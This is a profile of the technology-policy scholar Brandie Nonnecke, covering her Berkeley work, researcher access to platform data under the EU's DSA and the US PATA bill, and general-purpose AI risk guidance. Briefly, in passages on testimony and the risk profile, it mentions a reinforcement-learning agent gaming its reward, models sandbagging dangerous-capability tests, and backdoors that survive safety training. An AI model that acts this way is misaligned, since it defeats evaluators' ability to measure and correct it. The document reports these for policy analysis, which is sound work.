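# Brandie Nonnecke on AI governance, researcher access to platform data and technology policy

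## Nonnecke's career, from telecommunications research to AI advocacy

Brandie Nonnecke, a scholar of technology policy, founded the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, and ran it for more than six years. Since 2025 she has been senior director of policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington. Much of her academic work, including an article in *Science*, concerns platform data, the information that online services such as Facebook or YouTube hold about their users, their content and how their systems rank it. This ranking is done by recommender systems, software that chooses which content each user sees. She has also written guidance on general-purpose AI, models that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. Much of the argument at ARI is about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

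Nonnecke started out in graphic design. She took a bachelor's degree in design and advertising at Iowa State University, then a master's in journalism and mass communication, and worked there as a designer for the Center for Sustainable Rural Livelihoods, which operates in Uganda's Kamuli District. In a University of California profile, she recalls noticing while building the centre's website that most people in Kamuli owned a mobile phone, though they had no easy access to electricity and walked far for clean water. They paid to charge their phones in town, and farmers used them to help keep their crops and livestock healthy. Multinational companies were investing in telecommunications in a place with little other infrastructure, and Nonnecke wanted to know more about the policy behind that. In 2013 she finished a doctorate in mass communications at Pennsylvania State University, with an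 emphasis on telecommunications policy. The profile is friendly and was written years later, so its account may be tidier than the events were, but her degrees and their dates fit it.

### The California Report Card

After her doctorate, Nonnecke went to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society (CITRIS), an institute shared by four University of California campuses. She managed research and development for its Data and Democracy Initiative alongside Camille Crittenden, then CITRIS's deputy director, and Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor. They worked with the office of then-Lieutenant Governor Gavin Newsom to build the California Report Card, a website that opened on 28 January 2014.

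Government Technology's *California Report Card Already Leads to Action* describes how the report card worked. Visitors first graded the state from A+ to F on six issues: the rollout of the Affordable Care Act, public schools, the cost of state colleges, services for undocumented immigrants, marijuana law and same-sex marriage. The site then displayed the median grade. Visitors could then suggest an issue for the government to take up and grade other visitors' suggestions on the same scale. These suggestions helped determine which issues appeared in later versions.

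The GovLab's *The California Report Card* reports more than 7,000 participants, from almost every county, and more than 20,000 grades. That is about three grades per person for six issues, so many people presumably stopped early. Participants were also volunteers, so the grades are a poor measure of what Californians as a whole thought. Their suggestions were more useful. Disaster preparedness, which was not one of the six issues, became the top suggestion. Newsom, who admitted he had not expected this, announced on 20 March that he would make it a priority.

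"I didn't realize it at the time, but we were building a recommender system," Nonnecke later told the University of California. The software showed one person's content to others to see whether they agreed with it. She says the project taught her how strongly such systems influence behaviour and turned her towards the governance of social media. The Report Card used a similar mechanism to a commercial feed, but for a very different purpose. A commercial feed, as she describes it, uses data about people to keep them on the platform as long as possible, whereas the Report Card openly asked people for a grade and passed the results to an official. The project demonstrably changed Newsom's agenda, but there is much weaker evidence that it changed its users' behaviour.

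The same team reused the underlying system, called DevCAFE, in several countries. Nonnecke returned to Kamuli with a version that had infographics and audio instructions, which people used to assess how well their reproductive health training had worked.

### The Policy Lab and the AI Policy Hub

In late 2018, as the postdoctoral appointment ended, CITRIS made Nonnecke the first director of its new Policy Lab. The Lab recruited experts from the Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz campuses to help draft bills and to brief the state legislature and Congress. It also kept a database of AI bills in Congress and in California that listed each bill's subject, the stage it had reached and whether it had bipartisan support.

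Alongside this post, Nonnecke became an associate research professor at Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy and a faculty co-director of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology. She co-chaired the working group that drew up the university's AI recommendations, and from 2022 she led Our Better Web, a programme on online disinformation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Brandie Nonnecke*, she also founded the Public Interest Research Alliance, a coalition that wants shared principles for the use of platform data in research. She no longer directs the Lab, although some biographies still list her as director, and CITRIS now runs the Lab's work under the name CITRIS Tech Policy.

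CITRIS and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity launched the AI Policy Hub in March 2022 with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. Nonnecke co-directed it with Jessica Newman of the cybersecurity centre. Each year the Hub trained six Berkeley graduate students, deliberately drawn from a wide range of departments. Nonnecke stressed the first group's mix of disciplines in CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort*, but engineers have been the largest group since. In the second year, five of the six fellows came from electrical engineering and computer sciences.

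Each fellow spent the year researching one topic, developed policy recommendations from it and presented the work at a spring symposium. Jaiden Fairoze, a doctoral student in the 2024–25 group, worked on cryptographic methods for verifying where AI systems come from. In the same year, the law student Audrey Mitchell examined safeguards for the use of AI in legal proceedings, according to the CITRIS Policy Lab's *AI Policy Hub*. CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* reported three cohorts and 18 fellows in March 2026. CITRIS, which hosts the program, also credits the fellows with influencing national policy.

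### TecHype

In 2023 Nonnecke launched *TecHype*, a CITRIS Policy Lab video and podcast series for a wider public. In a typical episode she talks with one guest for about half an hour, first about what people get wrong about a technology, then about its benefits and risks, and finally about what engineers or lawmakers could do. Guests have included Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who analyses manipulated images; Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety; and the actor and director Alex Winter. Shorter episodes of eight to ten minutes explain a single law or bill, such as SB 1047, California's attempt to regulate the most powerful AI models. The latest episode on the podcast feed dates from April 2025, shortly before she left Berkeley.

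One early episode, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, dealt with misunderstandings about what "AI" is, according to UCSD-TV's *Debunking AI* (2023). When Publishers Weekly asked Nonnecke in June 2025 which misconceptions she encounters on the podcast, she said that people equate AI with generative AI, which produces text and images, and think it is new. She added that machine learning includes plain statistical methods such as linear regression, and that governments and companies have used it for decades.

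### Briefings in Washington, testimony in Sacramento

On the available record, her contact with Congress consists of two trips to Washington. In February 2019, she and Costas Spanos, then CITRIS's director, went there to talk about a new executive order on AI and to tell members of Congress about the Policy Lab. She returned in November 2023 with several University of California researchers, after the White House had issued another order on AI. They briefed the Senate Commerce Committee and members of Congress and spoke with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Nonnecke gave feedback to the order's drafters at a roundtable. The University of California describes the sessions in Congress as briefings, which are less formal than on-the-record testimony at a hearing.

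Nonnecke testified in California on 27 February 2024, at an informational hearing on AI held by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. By then, members had introduced more than 30 AI bills in the Assembly alone. The committee's agenda, *Understanding AI* (2024), lists her as the expert witness and the only speaker on the first panel. The transcript is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

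In the first half, she used fruit to explain machine learning. A program that has learned that an apple is round and red and has a stem will reject a green apple, a false negative, and accept a red tomato, a false positive. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, she showed a speedboat game. The program was supposed to win the race, but its reward was points, so it learned to circle forever collecting bonuses without finishing. She warned that a program that looks for cancer could go wrong in the same way, by basing its decision on something irrelevant.

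During questions, she recommended that California adopt the approach of the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on high-risk uses of AI regardless of the underlying technique. She liked that the Act makes companies address risks before a product goes on sale. In the United States, a job applicant can sue over a discriminatory hiring tool only after the harm has happened. She advised firmly against any law aimed at a single type of AI, and said that Newsom's executive order on generative AI was short-sighted and chased a shiny toy.

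This advice is hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have no single use for a regulator to classify. The EU Act does add safeguards for certain types of AI, as Nonnecke acknowledged in the same answer, and her own team had already written risk guidance for general-purpose models. Her broad view of what counts as AI also creates a problem. If linear regression counts, a law on "AI" could reach almost any spreadsheet, and the EU's envoy Gerard de Graaf told the same hearing that the EU did not want to cover every imaginable automated decision tool. Limiting the law to high-risk uses reduces this problem, since most spreadsheets would fall outside it, but somebody still has to decide which uses are high-risk.

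Nonnecke was blunter about enforcement. She said the industry was not regulating itself effectively, because companies have an incentive to assess risks in ways that let them carry on operating. She did not trust the new outside auditors much more, because a company could simply pay for a certificate, and she suggested that the state might license auditors.

The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, brought up some advocates' demand for a hard limit on how advanced AI may become. Nonnecke called this completely infeasible because companies would go ahead anyway. She also objected to the White House order's use of computing power as a proxy for risk, because developers could stay just under the threshold and newer models were getting better results from less computation. Her second objection is stronger, because the first relies on a prediction that companies would ignore a limit, and a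 law with serious penalties might deter them.

Her remarks on bias were less careful. She told members that AI does not create bias but reproduces what is already in society, then cited a government report that lists statistical bias separately from human and institutional bias. Statistical bias can come from the way engineers sample data or build a model, so her first claim is overstated. Her practical conclusion does not depend on that claim. She argued that no system can be free of every bias, so an auditor has to decide which one matters most in a given use and keep testing for it.

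### The privacy board and ARI

The next witness that afternoon was Ashkan Soltani, then executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which makes and enforces rules under the state's consumer privacy law. A year later, Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas appointed Nonnecke to the five-member board that governs the agency. CITRIS announced the appointment in February 2025 in *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*.

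Nonnecke is no longer on the California Privacy Protection Agency's board. The agency's *Audio Transcription* (2025) for 26 September records her taking part remotely, and its *Audio Transcription* (2025) for 7 November records her absence. Rivas appointed Nicole Ozer, a civil liberties lawyer, to the board on 12 January 2026, according to CalPrivacy's *Assembly Speaker's Office Appoints Nicole Ozer to the CPPA Board* (2026). Smalley identifies Ozer as Nonnecke's replacement in *California privacy agency appoints surveillance expert to board*. Nonnecke had therefore served for less than a year.

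Nonnecke had moved to ARI by June 2025 and has stayed there. The group's staff page, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Brandie Nonnecke*, lists her as senior policy director. Her undated contributor biography at Tech Policy Press also places her at ARI and describes her Berkeley posts and TecHype in the past tense.

Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. It describes itself as bipartisan and is a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than a charity. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists its supporters as Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving and individual donors, including both founders. ARI takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States, and says it operates independently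 of its donors. Coefficient Giving is a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant of $3 million over two years from its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), like the AI Policy Hub, gets part of its money from funders who worry about catastrophic risks, while Nonnecke had urged legislators in Sacramento to attend to the ordinary systems already making decisions about people. ARI works on both kinds of problem, and one of its ten principles, "regulating according to risk", is close to what she told the Assembly. ARI's *Our Priorities* opposes any preemption of state AI rules until strong federal safeguards exist, and Nonnecke has since written for the group in defence of state laws.

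## Access to platform data for independent researchers

Researchers who study social media depend on the companies they study for data. In *Ensuring Platform Transparency and Accountability*, a December 2020 brief for the Day One Project, Nonnecke argued that these companies were using privacy law as a reason to withhold data. According to the brief, outsiders had used platform data to collect evidence of atrocities, identify foreign attempts to sway voters and uncover how terrorist groups recruit. The EU's new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the new California Consumer Privacy Act then put pressure on platforms to restrict access. Nonnecke argued that the platforms interpreted these laws too cautiously, and that by shutting out third parties they also shielded themselves from scrutiny.

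According to CITRIS, the brief was addressed to the incoming Biden administration. Nonnecke asked it to ensure that any new federal privacy law allowed public-interest research. She also proposed that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hold a workshop, after which a federal working group would write principles and technical standards for access. None of these steps would have required platforms to share data. Clearer guidance might help companies that are unsure what the law allows, but companies that benefit from interpreting it cautiously have little reason to change.

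### The *Science* article and two proposed laws

In February 2022, Nonnecke and Camille Carlton, then communications manager at the Center for Humane Technology, argued in the *Science* article *EU and US legislation seek to open up digital platform data* that platforms have few obligations to share data and possibly stronger business reasons not to. They preferred binding law to voluntary codes of practice because, as CITRIS summarised it, large platforms may not feel bound by anything less than a mandate.

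They compared two proposals. The first was the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), which US senators from both parties had proposed in December 2021 and which was still a discussion draft. Under PATA, researchers would send their proposals to the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic science, which would decide whether to approve them. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, would then work with the platform to manage the release of data. The commission could also require platforms to disclose information to help researchers and journalists assess harms.

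The other proposal was the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which became law later that year. Under its Article 40, researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that applies the DSA in a member state. The coordinator gives approved applicants the status of "vetted researchers" and sends the platform a formal request for the data. The research must concern a systemic risk, such as large-scale harm to elections, health or fundamental rights, and the service must have more than 45 million users in the EU. The DSA leaves the scientific judgement to a regulator rather than to a science agency, as PATA does.

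Nonnecke told the Berkeley writer Edward Lempinen that she had two worries about the proposals. Only well-equipped institutions might be able to meet the requirements for data management and cybersecurity, which would make the researchers with access a less diverse group. Platforms might also hand over data without the context needed to interpret it, such as how they had cleaned or modified it. For example, if a platform deletes suspected bots before sharing its records, a researcher who doesn't know this may mistake the deletion for a real fall in activity.

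In the same interview she compared the platforms to tobacco companies, which denied the evidence on cancer until Congress acted. She conceded that platforms' effects are unlike cancer and harder to assess, but called the harms "real, tangible, visible". Seeing a harm does not establish its cause, and much of her next proposal deals with that problem.

### Does the feed cause depression?

The European Commission asked for comments before writing the delegated act, which would set the detailed rules for vetted researchers. Nonnecke, Stray and colleagues (2023) responded on 28 May 2023 with four requests in *Delegated Regulation on data access provided for in the Digital Services Act*. Her co-authors were Jonathan Stray of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Luca Belli of Sator Labs and Jared Lewis of the CITRIS Policy Lab. All four signed in a personal capacity.

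One of their examples is whether recommender systems make people depressed or depressed people use recommender systems more. Suppose a platform hands over a year of activity records along with users' answers to a survey about mood. People who spend three hours a day on the recommended feed turn out to be more depressed than people who spend twenty minutes. The feed may be responsible. But depressed people may also go out less and scroll more, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both. The gap in the records is a sum of two quantities:

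*observed gap = effect of the feed on heavy users + gap that would exist anyway*

The records contain only the total. Adding ten million users would make that total more precise but would not split it. Following the same people over time helps somewhat by showing whether scrolling increased before mood fell, but early depression can change someone's habits before it appears in a survey.

An experiment separates the feed's effect on depression from differences that already existed between users. In an A/B test, the platform randomly gives some users the usual feed and others a different one, perhaps with posts in date order. Because the assignment is random, the groups start out about equally depressed, and a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the feed. The submission asks the Commission to interpret Article 37 of the DSA, which requires independent audits, as giving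 auditors a right to run such tests.

The submission's claim that there is no other reliable way to answer basic causal questions is a little too strong. Sometimes a feature reaches one region months before another, and researchers can compare the two. But outsiders rarely know when a platform changed its feed, so even this comparison usually requires the company's help. Experiments also have limits, because an eight-week test reveals little about the effects of years of use, and users with the new feed still see posts by friends whose behaviour is shaped by the old one. The co-authors accept that auditors would have to follow the ethics of human experimentation, protect privacy and take account of disruption to the business. The ethical problem is smaller if the auditors expect the new feed to be gentler than the current one.

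### Sending the query to the data

Nonnecke and her co-authors were wary of giving universities raw data. They noted that an academic had supplied Cambridge Analytica with its Facebook data, and that few universities could defend themselves against a determined attacker. They also disliked "clean rooms", secure facilities from which researchers cannot copy data, because using one may require travel. Their preferred default was remote execution, in which researchers send their programs to run where the data is held.

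For the depression experiment, the platform would first publish a synthetic dataset with invented people but the same columns as the real one, such as the assigned feed, minutes of use and a monthly mood score. The researcher would use it to write and debug a program that averages the mood scores for each feed in each month and leaves out any group small enough to expose an individual. The platform's data scientists would then read the code, check that its results were sufficiently aggregated and run it on the real records. For a one-year test of two feeds, the researcher would receive 24 averages, and no individual's record would leave the company.

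The program could still use detailed histories internally, such as to follow each person's mood from month to month, and reviewers would only have to inspect the code. A remote query protects privacy, but it doesn't solve the causal problem. If nobody had run the experiment, the same program could still return 24 averages for heavy and light users, but they wouldn't show whether heavy use caused any difference in mood. The platform also needs a measure of depression, which time spent scrolling doesn't provide. Somebody would have to survey users or infer their mood from their posts, and an inferred mood is itself sensitive health information.

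### Exploratory research and independent vetting

Article 40 requires researchers to specify their question and data in advance. Nonnecke and her co-authors objected that this favours confirming known risks over finding new ones. Researchers can't apply to study a pattern they haven't thought of, such as harm concentrated among people who scroll after midnight. They therefore asked for a "high-value" API, an interface that would let vetted researchers' programs continuously retrieve data relevant to systemic risks. Other researchers would have free access to a simpler public API. In an exploratory search, a researcher who examines a hundred subgroups at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect about five false alarms, so anything found this way needs a fresh test.

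Finally, they asked for an independent body to help the coordinators vet researchers and projects. It would organise peer review, spot duplicate applications and advise on the GDPR. Urgent work, such as a study of risks to an approaching election, would go first. They expected most early applications to be poorly designed, because researchers would not know what data a platform held or how to interpret it.

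The submission also suggests that vetting institutions instead of individuals might work better. Approved institutions would form a network, each authorised for certain fields, with rules on physical storage and a ban on exporting data. That could cut paperwork, but it could also worsen the exclusion that Nonnecke warned of in 2022, since rich universities would find it easiest to qualify. Tech Policy Press' *The World's Growing Information Black Box* reports that ten employees of a small Iraqi civic group had used CrowdTangle, Meta's old monitoring tool, but only one obtained access under the stricter rules for its replacement. Remote queries would reduce this exclusion, because a small college can write a program without running a secure data centre. If they were the main route to access, there would be much less reason to require expensive storage.

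Letting platform staff review and run the queries is harder to reconcile with independence. According to the submission itself, platforms' involvement in vetting would call the independence of research into question. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) report in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* that several platforms would rather not share data directly. Under one suggestion, researchers would state hypotheses and the platforms would test them, an arrangement known as "independence by permission". The Berkeley proposal is better because the researcher writes the analysis and an independent body oversees its execution.

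Oversight of the code would not catch every problem. Pierri and colleagues describe a collaboration between Meta and outside academics around the 2020 US election. A later analysis found that the research had made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because it did not disclose temporary changes to the algorithm. The same thing could happen in the depression study. If the company softened its usual feed during the test, even a properly written query would make the platform look better than it normally is. The overseer would need both the code and a log of changes to the feed, the kind of context Nonnecke had asked for in 2022.

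### Privacy, trade secrets and free speech

Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar who once worked on transparency reporting at Google, supports disclosure laws but sees drawbacks that their advocates tend to overlook. In *Statement of Daphne Keller* (2022), she told a Senate subcommittee that we cannot have both the best research and the best privacy. Even aggregate data can expose individuals. In the depression study, someone could request the average mood of everyone in a town, then the average for everyone except one person, and calculate that person's score from the two. Each query looks harmless on its own, so a reviewer would have to track them together. Adding random noise to the results helps, but Keller pointed out that such tools can interfere with research on small or marginalised groups.

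Aggregated data also can't answer some research questions. A researcher who wants to know what a depressed teenager's feed contained, for example, needs to see the posts. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit the DSA's failure to define "data" by narrowing it to aggregated, predefined datasets, which are poorly suited to qualitative research. Remote execution as a default would fit that narrow reading, so it makes more sense as one of several ways to access data.

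Keller also warned that disclosure laws could let the government get around Americans' protections against surveillance if data that platforms had to share lost its legal protection. The current version of PATA partly answers the privacy objection. Researchers could not request direct messages, biometric data or precise location, according to PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. PolicySoup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* also mentions provisions for withholding data from government requests and for reviewing research before publication. Prepublication review would protect users and trade secrets, but it would also give officials a say over research that may embarrass the government.

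The DSA allows a platform to object to a data request on trade secret grounds and propose changes. The objection is weak for a query about averages of users' moods, which reveal little about how a feed works, and stronger for a request to see the ranking system itself. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) records another reply to platforms, from a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. She noted that platforms call their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling it to paying customers.

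The free-speech objection is specific to the United States. Keller expected platforms to argue that forced disclosure violates the First Amendment, and feared that badly drafted rules would push them towards blunter moderation. Supporters of PATA reply that speech is already restricted, because researchers and journalists who use automated tools to collect public posts risk lawsuits. The Knight First Amendment Institute backs the bill partly because it would protect them. This is a good argument for the legal protection, but it does not justify PATA's requirement that platforms publicly describe their ranking algorithms, which is probably the part most open to a First Amendment challenge.

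### What the delegated act provides

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* is dated 1 July 2025, two years after the Berkeley submission. It overlaps with the submission in places, but other researchers had also sent comments, and the overlap is not evidence that the submission influenced the regulation.

There is no standing independent body. Van de Kerkhof (2025) explains in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* that a coordinator may consult an independent expert. The coordinator where the platform is established makes the decision, and for most large platforms that is Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) describes a British taskforce's plan for something closer to an independent institution, a statutory intermediary whose main job would be to provide access to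 data. It would be built in stages, alongside better rules for collecting public posts and for users who donate their own data. Donated data could help with the depression question, since volunteers can also answer a survey about their mood.

The submission had asked for a richer interface, but the act instead requires platforms to publish catalogues describing the data they hold, which van de Kerkhof compares to a restaurant menu. The catalogues need not be complete, so researchers may still have to guess what other data a platform has. Researchers must also still justify in advance why they need particular data, which leaves the complaint about exploratory research largely unaddressed.

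The Digital Services Act gives auditors no right to run experiments; it covers only data sharing with vetted researchers. Audits are separate, and platforms publish them each year with their own risk assessments (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Researchers have asked for data from the A/B tests that platforms already run. Using this data would be a cheaper way to study the feed's effect on depression, if a platform had tested a relevant change and measured mood.

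The act allows remote execution but does not make it the default. Researchers propose a method of access, and the coordinator chooses one for each request. The coordinator may consult the platform about this choice, but the researcher has no formal part in that discussion.

### Access in 2026

Applications for non-public data have moved slowly. The procedure can take 150 working days, or about seven months, before any extensions: 80 for the coordinator to prepare a request, 15 for the platform to respond, 15 for a decision on its objections and 40 for mediation. Pierri and colleagues expected the first decisions in late February 2026. On 19 May the Commission and several coordinators met the platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). MLex's *Researchers' data access discussed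 with big tech at European Commission meeting* (2026) reports that 49 researchers had used the mechanism by then, mostly to seek information on illegal content, advertising transparency and AI risks.

In mid-September, Weller said the coordinators had approved none of the applications for non-public data. They were reviewing the applications closely and going through several rounds with applicants. Applicants need a data management plan, a data protection impact assessment and security that meets international standards, and must apply separately for each platform. Weller also called the new data catalogues superficial.

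Nonnecke and her co-authors had foreseen much of this, including overstretched coordinators and researchers who don't know what to ask for. An independent body would have faced the same sparse catalogues, so it is hard to tell how much it would have helped. The security requirements bear out her 2022 worry about well-equipped institutions. Pierri and colleagues add that researchers often need data to win a grant, and need a grant to get through the application for data.

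Researchers apply directly to the platforms for data that is already public, which is a separate route. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, found inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data in the route's first year. Many applications under Article 40 have failed or are still pending, and Weller reported only a few successes. The Commission has, however, enforced the law on access to public data. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission found that X had kept researchers out through restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews, tight quotas and a ban on automated collection. The decision bars platforms from using prices to restrict research or rejecting researchers because of their affiliation or location. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit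 an action plan.

Breaching the DSA can cost a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission widened the law's reach in August 2026 by adding Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of very large services.

PATA has no such powers yet. Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy reintroduced it on 1 December 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Congress' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025). The new version would cover platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States. The National Science Foundation would still judge research projects, and the Federal Trade Commission would set privacy and security rules. Platforms would also have to publish data dictionaries, which explain what each field in a dataset means. This would partly address Nonnecke's concern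 about missing context. Only researchers at US universities and nonprofits could apply, whereas the DSA accepts academic researchers from anywhere. The American Psychological Association and Mozilla are among the supporters listed in the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). The bill is still in committee and has not come to a vote.

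## Standards, impact assessments and purchasing rules for AI

Nonnecke wanted binding law for platform data, but the AI guidance she helped write at Berkeley is voluntary. It builds on the AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The framework has four functions: Govern (setting policies and responsibilities), Map (identifying risks in context), Measure (testing and rating the system) and Manage (deciding whether to avoid, reduce or accept a risk).

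NIST wrote the framework for every kind of AI, so it is very general. A risk-management profile adapts it to one kind of technology or use. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) does this for general-purpose AI. Nonnecke is the third of its eight authors, most of whom are from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

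The profile is mainly for the few developers that train the largest models. It covers both models that a company keeps in-house and models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. Companies that build products on someone else's model need only parts of it, and it does not cover small single-purpose systems. The profile focuses on the original developer because many products may depend on the same model, and its developer is best placed to find a flaw before it spreads.

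They give priority to nine steps, which they treat as the minimum for anyone using the profile:

- Take on the risks that your organisation is better placed to handle than others in the supply chain (Govern).
- Tell downstream developers, regulators, users and affected communities about the risks you find (Govern).
- Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and effects (Map).
- Work out whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm (Map).
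- Set limits on unacceptable risk (Map).
- Use red teams, people who attack the system as an adversary would (Measure).
- Keep track of important risks even if nobody can measure them yet (Measure).
- Reduce risks throughout the model's life, for example through independent audits and staged release (Manage).
- Go back over all of these before each major decision to proceed (Manage).

### From a limit to a decision

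If a developer worries that its next model could help a novice make a chemical weapon, it has to write down how much risk it would refuse to accept before training starts. Barrett and colleagues recommend a limit that rules out any substantial probability of severe harm without adequate safeguards. The limit can be a number, a description or both, and it should reflect what society finds unacceptable as well as how much risk the company is willing to take.

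The developer might ask chemists to write 100 test questions and decide that a model that answers 50 correctly would be seriously useful to a novice. Large models sometimes turn out to have abilities that nobody expected, so the authors suggest a margin of safety. The developer therefore sets its limit at 30. (These figures are only an illustration, since the profile leaves such numbers to the developer.)

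Testing begins well before the model is finished. The developer scales up the model in steps and tests it after each one, while a red team looks for ways around the safeguards. Scores of 12 and then 24 would be a warning. A score of 34 would cross the limit, and under the NIST guidance that the authors adopt, the developer should then safely stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk.

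The developer might filter the training data and test again, or it might restrict who can use the model. Restricting access leaves the score at 34 but makes it less likely that a dangerous user gets the answers. Somebody then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The authors want the developer to record which options it considered and why it chose as it did, and to publish much of this.

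Restricting access no longer works once the weights are public, because the developer can't shut down other people's copies. The authors therefore recommend that the developer start with a closed release and publish the weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm and it is confident that it has the risks under control. They expect that confidence to be hardest to reach for the most capable models.

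This procedure is sensible, but it leaves the developer a lot of discretion. Companies can interpret "substantial" and "adequate" differently, and a company that wants to launch could raise its limit from 30 to 40. Written records would make such a change easier to spot if outsiders could see them. A model may also perform below its ability on a test for dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and a 20-point margin would be too small if its score were 40 points too low.

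### Trials, updates and agents

The Berkeley team tested its guidance on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 after their release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*. The team later did the same with newer models. Retrospective tests can show whether the guidance makes sense for real systems, but they come too late to affect a launch.

Version 1.1, published in January 2025, added sandbagging and expanded the material on manipulation, job losses and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It also covers backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The profile cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained backdoors into language models and then failed to remove the deceptive behaviour with standard safety training. The profile's "fix it and test again" step may therefore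 not always work.

The new version also added actions from NIST's own July 2024 profile for generative AI. Its legal guidance soon became outdated because it describes reporting duties under the 2023 White House order on AI, which was revoked on 20 January 2025. Nonnecke had given feedback to the order's drafters.

Version 1.1 identifies AI agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions themselves, as a source of risk but leaves a fuller treatment for later. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a 67-page profile for agents in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Five of the profile's six authors had worked on version 1.1. Nonnecke, who had left for ARI, is not an author.

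While still at Berkeley, she also co-authored a guide to generative AI for organisations, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. The researchers interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 300 people in similar jobs. Google, which sells generative AI, paid for the project.

### What a human rights assessment adds

Nonnecke's work on assessing AI predates the profile. She and Philip Dawson, a technology and human rights fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, wrote *Human Rights Implications of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Nonnecke and Dawson, 2021), a discussion paper that the school published on 21 October 2021. Nonnecke and Dawson warned that poorly designed assessments could perpetuate the harms they were supposed to prevent. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, commissioned an expanded version a year later, *Human rights impact assessments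 for AI* (Nonnecke and Dawson, 2022).

An algorithmic impact assessment usually starts with the system and its data, while a human rights assessment starts with the people the system affects. If a police force wants to use facial recognition, someone doing an algorithmic assessment might measure how often it misidentifies people from different groups and check whether officers can understand its results. A human rights assessor asks which rights are at stake, whether someone the police wrongly stop can challenge the decision, what legal protections exist and whether this force has a history of abuse.

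Nonnecke and Dawson point out that the risk of misidentification can discourage people from assembling or speaking freely. Accuracy alone may not solve this, because a protester who fears being recognised has more to fear from a system that works well. A purely technical assessment would still rate that system higher. For the same reason, Nonnecke and Dawson caution against deciding at the outset that only privacy or discrimination matters.

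The assessor then has to rank the harms. The National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025) describes a method that first considers how many people a harm could affect, how serious it would be and how fully it could be repaired, and then how likely it is. A few long wrongful detentions could therefore outrank thousands of brief delays. The Berkeley profile applies some of the same ideas. It includes questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as how a system might affect peaceful assembly, and recommends that developers consider the size of a harm as well as its likelihood.

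A developer can answer those questions without consulting anyone outside the company, but Nonnecke and Dawson wanted more people involved. They expected technology firms, which know their own systems best, to run most algorithmic assessments, and worried that these firms would have too much say over what the assessments covered. For large and complex projects, they wanted consultation with independent human rights experts, civil society groups and affected people. They also asked governments to help such groups take part in writing technical standards, for example by subsidising travel. This help matters because a small rights group, unlike a large company, usually can't send staff to years of standards meetings.

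The timing of an assessment also matters. Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar only after the genocide of the Rohingya, and scholars criticised it for missing the most important harms of the company's AI tools. In Toronto, assessors consulted experts and local people and examined more than 50 technologies proposed for a "smart city" district before the project had final approval. Sidewalk Labs, an affiliate of Google's parent company, planned the district but never built it. The final assessment never became public, so it is hard to know how much it contributed to that outcome.

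A process on this scale would be far too expensive for most software. Nonnecke and Dawson suggest lighter assessments for smaller projects. This is reasonable, but a developer that classifies its own project can avoid scrutiny by understating the risk.

### The University of California's rules

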